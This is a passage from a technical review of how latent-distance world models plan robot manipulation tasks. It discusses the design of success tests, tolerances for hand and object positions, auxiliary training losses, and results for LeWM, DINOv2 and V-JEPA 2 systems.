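OGBench's cube task has the opposite rule, under which the cube must be within 4 cm of its goal position and the arm can be anywhere. This fits the purpose of the task, but the cube's start and goal positions are often nearly the same, so doing nothing can succeed, as it did in Sommer and Schilling's trials. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) found that doing nothing passed 42.7% of episodes with goals 25 steps away. When the gripper also had to end within 4 cm of its goal position, the figure fell to 2.7%.

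When the cube already meets the success rule at the start of an episode, the gripper condition prevents an automatic success, but the episode then tests only reaching. An agent that cannot move a cube can still pass by matching the arm's position. Discarding pairs that already meet the cube rule at the start, as You and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Fu and colleagues also ran trials that began at the first frame of each recording. LeWM succeeded in all of them when the goal was 25 steps ahead and in none when it was 50 steps ahead. The recordings show a scripted routine for picking up and placing the cube, which probably begins by moving the arm to the cube. The nearer goals may therefore not have required LeWM to move the cube.

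### Choosing a hand tolerance for stacking and coffee

Hara and Suzuki added two tasks from MimicGen, which generates robot demonstrations from a few human ones. In stack, the arm places one cube on another; in coffee, it inserts a pod into a coffee machine. MimicGen had no test for reaching a state 25 steps ahead, so they wrote one that required the objects to be within 4 cm of their goal positions and the hand (the end of the arm) within 2 cm.

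They rejected a hand tolerance of 4 cm because too many trials passed before the robot moved:

| | Stack, 4 cm | Stack, 2 cm | Coffee, 4 cm | Coffee, 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that pass at the start | 5.4% | 1.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| LeWM's success rate | 59% | 30% | 60% | 34% |

Hara and Suzuki rescored the same runs from saved states, so the difference in success rates is due only to the test. At 1 cm, LeWM succeeded in 0.7% of stack trials and 4.7% of coffee trials, rates so low that models are hard to compare.

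The test accepted 0.15% of states from unrelated recordings in stack and 4.7% in coffee. Without the hand condition, the coffee figure would have been 24.6%, presumably because the pod ends up in the machine in every recording. Including the robot in a success test can therefore be reasonable when the object's position alone does not identify the goal.

### How precisely the latents encode the hand

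If the test allows a hand error of 2 cm, a planner needs a cost function that can distinguish between a hand 1 cm from its goal and one 3 cm away. To see whether the latents were precise enough, Hara and Suzuki fitted a linear formula that converts a latent into a hand position. They tested it on 5,000 frames from stack that they had not used for training.

| Encoder | Median error in hand position |
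|---|---|
| LeWM | 3.2 cm |
| DINOv2, small | 3.1 cm |
| DINOv2, large | 2.1 cm |
| V-JEPA 2 | 4.0 cm |

All four errors exceed the tolerance, but they were measured on encoded images, while the planner scores predicted latents. In a separate measurement on LeWM's predicted final latents, the median error was 1.47 cm, and 26% of errors exceeded 2 cm. The imprecision could therefore affect a substantial minority of plans, but the 3.2 cm figure probably overstates the problem.

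### Training on the quantities in the test

Hara and Suzuki's remedy is to add a term to the world model's training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{wm}} + \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{d_k}\left(\overline{\lVert W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)} \rVert^2} + \overline{\lVert W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)} \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{wm}}$ is the original loss, $p_t^{(k)}$ is the true value of quantity $k$ (such as the hand position), $d_k$ is its number of coordinates and $\lambda_k$ is a weight. $W_k$ is a linear function learned along with the model, and the bars are averages over a short clip. $W_k$ has to recover the quantity from both the encoded latent $z_t$ and the predicted latent $\hat z_t$, because planning compares predicted latents with an encoded goal.

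After training, the program discards the formula. The planner still needs only images and minimises ordinary latent distance. Training on the hand position reduced LeWM's hand error on stack from 3.2 to 0.14 cm.

Hara and Suzuki ran each new model and its baseline on the same 2,000 trials, or 1,000 for some systems with pretrained encoders. Each trial allowed 50 steps and counted as a success if the model passed the success test at any step. They compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the trials where one model succeeded and the other failed. If two equally good models had six such trials, the chance that all six would favour the same model would be $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 3%.

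Pairing makes the test sensitive, but each condition in the main comparison had only one training seed. A significant result therefore shows that two particular trained networks differ, but doesn't establish that the extra loss reliably helps. When Hara and Suzuki trained three seeds of one stack model on both hand and object positions, the gains were 11.4, 3.7 and 1.4 percentage points. Most of the effects below are smaller than this 10-point spread.

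| Model and task | Baseline success | Trained on hand | Trained on object | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, stack | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.05* |
| LeWM, coffee | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9* | −0.6 |
| LeWM, cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | +3.4* | +3.25* |
| LeWM, PushT | 91.5% | +2.0* | +0.2 | +3.5* |
| DINOv2-S system, stack | 32.0% | +7.1* | −7.7* | +4.2* |

Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a significant difference. The DINOv2-S system resembles DINO-WM. It uses the small DINOv2 encoder and gives the predictor the hand position as an input. A version with the large encoder gained 3.6 points on stack when trained on the hand.

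Training on every quantity in the test never significantly reduced success. In the cube task, where the hand is not part of the test, training on the hand made almost no difference.

On PushT, training on the hand (here, the pusher) raised the success rate by two points because the pusher reached its goal more often. The share of trials with the pusher within 10 units of its goal rose from 23.5% to 28.5%. The model was no better at moving the block, which was within 15 units and 20° of its goal in 93.3% of trials before and 93.4% after.

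### Results by what had to move

Hara and Suzuki divided the trials into two kinds. In a reach-only trial, the object starts within tolerance of its goal position, so the robot only has to move its hand. In a manipulation trial, the robot has to move the object too.

| Model on stack | Reach-only trials | Manipulation trials |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM, baseline | 44.8% of 980 | 16.1% of 1,020 |
| Trained on hand | +5.9* | −8.2* |
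| Trained on object | −7.9* | +6.8* |
| Trained on both | +9.1* | +1.2 |
| DINOv2-S system, baseline | 61.2% of 474 | 5.7% of 526 |
| Trained on hand | +9.3* | +5.1* |
| Trained on object | −19.8* | +3.2 |
| Trained on both | +2.7 | +5.5* |

The overall success rate mostly measures reaching. By these percentages, about 290 of the DINOv2-S baseline's 320 successes came from reach-only trials, as did roughly 440 of LeWM's 600. The 7.7-point fall after training on the object also came from reaching. Over 1,000 trials, the model lost about 94 successes in reach-only trials and gained about 17 in manipulation trials.

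With LeWM, training on the hand hardly changed the overall success rate because a gain in reaching offset a loss in manipulation. Hara and Suzuki examined the manipulation trials that both the hand-trained model and the baseline failed. The planner's median final hand error fell from 5.1 cm with the baseline to 3.2 cm, but its object error rose from 9.8 to 11.1 cm. The objects came within tolerance at some point in 15% of these trials, down from 27%.

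This trade-off does not occur in every task. In the coffee task, training on the object significantly improved results on reach-only trials. In PushT, training on either quantity alone did not significantly worsen results on either kind of trial.

Information missing from the latent does not fully explain the trade-off either. After LeWM was trained on the object, the linear formula recovered the hand position more accurately than before, yet success in reach-only trials fell. After it was trained on the hand, the error for the lower cube rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm, which may have contributed to the drop in success in manipulation trials.

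#### Better readout, lower success

Hara and Suzuki also tried the hand loss with V-JEPA 2's encoder, again without retraining the encoder. On stack, the error in the hand position recovered from predicted latents fell from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but success also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4%. The starting error was already within the 2 cm tolerance, so there may have been little to gain from reducing it.

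That does not explain why success fell. Rescaling the latent dimensions so that a few highly variable ones could not dominate the distance did not restore the baseline success rate. Measuring distance along the directions that encode the hand did not restore it either, and the cause is unknown.

Better ranking of plans did not guarantee a higher success rate. For 400 stack trials, Hara and Suzuki used latent distance to rank the demonstrated actions against 63 noisy copies. The demonstrated actions ranked in the top five in 50% of trials with the LeWM baseline, 83% after training on both quantities and 85% after training on the hand alone. Yet the model trained on the hand alone had a slightly lower success rate than the baseline. Ranking variations on a good plan is easier than finding one, so this test may not reveal errors that matter during a search.

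### Latent distance against hand and object error

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the hand and the object affect latent distance. In nine simulated Meta-World tasks, they moved the arm and the object independently and encoded the resulting images. Shifting only the hand by 5 cm increased latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target by its success threshold. The bias towards the arm also appeared with raw pixels and several other encoders, including DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2.

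The exact ratio depends on the size of the thresholds, but suppose it is 5. An image with the hand in place and the object just outside its tolerance is then at a latent distance of about 1 from the goal, while one with the object in place and the hand 5 cm away is at a distance of 5. The planner therefore chooses the first outcome, even though only the second passes a test of the object's position.

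As with LeWM in TwoRoom, the latents contained the object's position, since a linear formula could recover it. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's state can be easy to decode but barely affect latent distance.

Sakib and colleagues then gave the planner the simulator's exact dynamics. It solved none of 72 object episodes when the target was the final goal image, but 65 when the target was 20 steps ahead on a recorded demonstration, using the same cost. Matching a nearby arm pose from a successful recording tends to move the object as well, so a cost that gives more weight to the arm than to the object can still produce the right behaviour.

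For pairs of neighbouring recorded states in PushT, latent distance correctly ranked which had the block closer to the goal only 54% of the time, little better than chance. With goals 150 steps away, LeWM succeeded in 5% of trials and often parked the pusher while leaving the block behind. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues saw the same behaviour in agents trained on VAE distance.

Jia and colleagues found better agreement on short Meta-World tasks. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen success had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. This probability was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the image the robot actually reached, but 0.54 when they used the predicted outcome of the same actions. In one trial, the model predicted an open door, but the real door stayed half open.

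These results are probably compatible with those of Sakib and colleagues, whose planner did well with nearby goals but failed with distant ones. Latent distance on real images can be a good guide over a short range, but prediction errors can make it useless for choosing between plans.

A wide search makes such errors worse. If a planner picks the lowest cost among $N$ equally good plans, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning cost is too low by about

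$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

For 9,000 plans, this is 4.3 standard deviations. CEM's plans are not independent, so the number is only a rough guide.

Jia and colleagues found a different cause of failure on PushT. In 17 of 20 failures, the demonstrated actions had a lower latent-distance cost than all 900 of the planner's recorded candidates. Latent distance would have favoured a successful plan in those 17 cases, but the planner had not found one.

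*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared latent distance with the hand's true distance from its goal pose in a simulated kitchen. With V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder, the Spearman correlations between the two distances were 0.35, 0.41 and 0.53 for three cameras. The success rate was 72% for reaching, 63% for picking up an object, 20% for rotating one and 0% for placing one. The planner had help in these runs because it used the true target position until the hand was within 30 cm.

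Replacing only the predictor raised overall success from 35% to 58%, although the correlation fell for two of the three cameras. So how well latent distance tracks the hand is a poor indicator of success with objects.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on physical robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. Each percentage below covers 20 trials, ten per laboratory, except for the reaching results, which they did not divide by object.

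| Task | Goal images | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 1 | 100% (no object) | 100% (no object) |
| Grasp | 1 | 65% | 25% |
| Reach while holding the object | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Pick and place | 3 | 80% | 65% |

In three plotted reaching runs, the hand moved closer to its goal at every step and came within 4 cm of it. Assran and colleagues also plotted the latent cost of different single movements for one reaching task. The movement with the lowest cost was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. The robot can make up the rest because it replans after every action.

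The cup was hard to grasp because the arm usually had to put one finger inside it and grip the rim, while for the box it had to open its fingers wide enough. A small error in the hand's position or finger opening can therefore prevent a grasp even if it does not matter for reaching.

Pick and place had a higher success rate than grasping, even though it includes a grasp. This may be because the robot received three goal images in turn, showing the grasp, the object near its destination, and the final goal. The program moved to the next image after a fixed number of steps. The extra images break the task into shorter stages, much like the nearby targets used by Sakib and colleagues.

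Later results with a single goal image were weaker. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports success rates of 50% for grasping, 24% for lifting and 10% for pick and place on a Franka arm. Average task progress on pick and place was 38%, so the robot often completed part of the task without finishing it. The model, objects and success rules differ from those of Assran and colleagues, so the weaker results cannot be attributed to the number of goal images alone.

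### Reading a latent-distance curve without true positions

A learning curve that shows only latent distance, such as the one for RIG's physical robot, can fall because the object moved, the arm moved, or both. In settings like those of Sakib and colleagues, the arm's movement alone can account for most of the fall. The distance can also be high when the object has reached its goal, if the hand is a few centimetres out of place.

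The latent-distance curve is more informative when it is computed from images of states the robot actually reached and the goal is nearby, as in the Meta-World tasks of Jia and colleagues. A fall in predicted distance is weaker evidence. In 133 reach-only coffee trials, Hara and Suzuki found that the hand position decoded from LeWM's predictions was a median of 2.9 cm from the goal, but the hand was 6.3 cm away after the robot carried out the actions.

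The curve is easier to interpret with a reference image that shows the arm in its goal pose and the object still at its starting position. Suppose the latent distance to the goal is 100 at the start of an episode and 15 for the reference image. A robot that ends at 15 may not have touched the object. A final distance of 5 rules out the exact state in the reference image, but the object may still be outside a 4 cm tolerance. Checking this requires measuring the object's final position, at least in a sample of trials.
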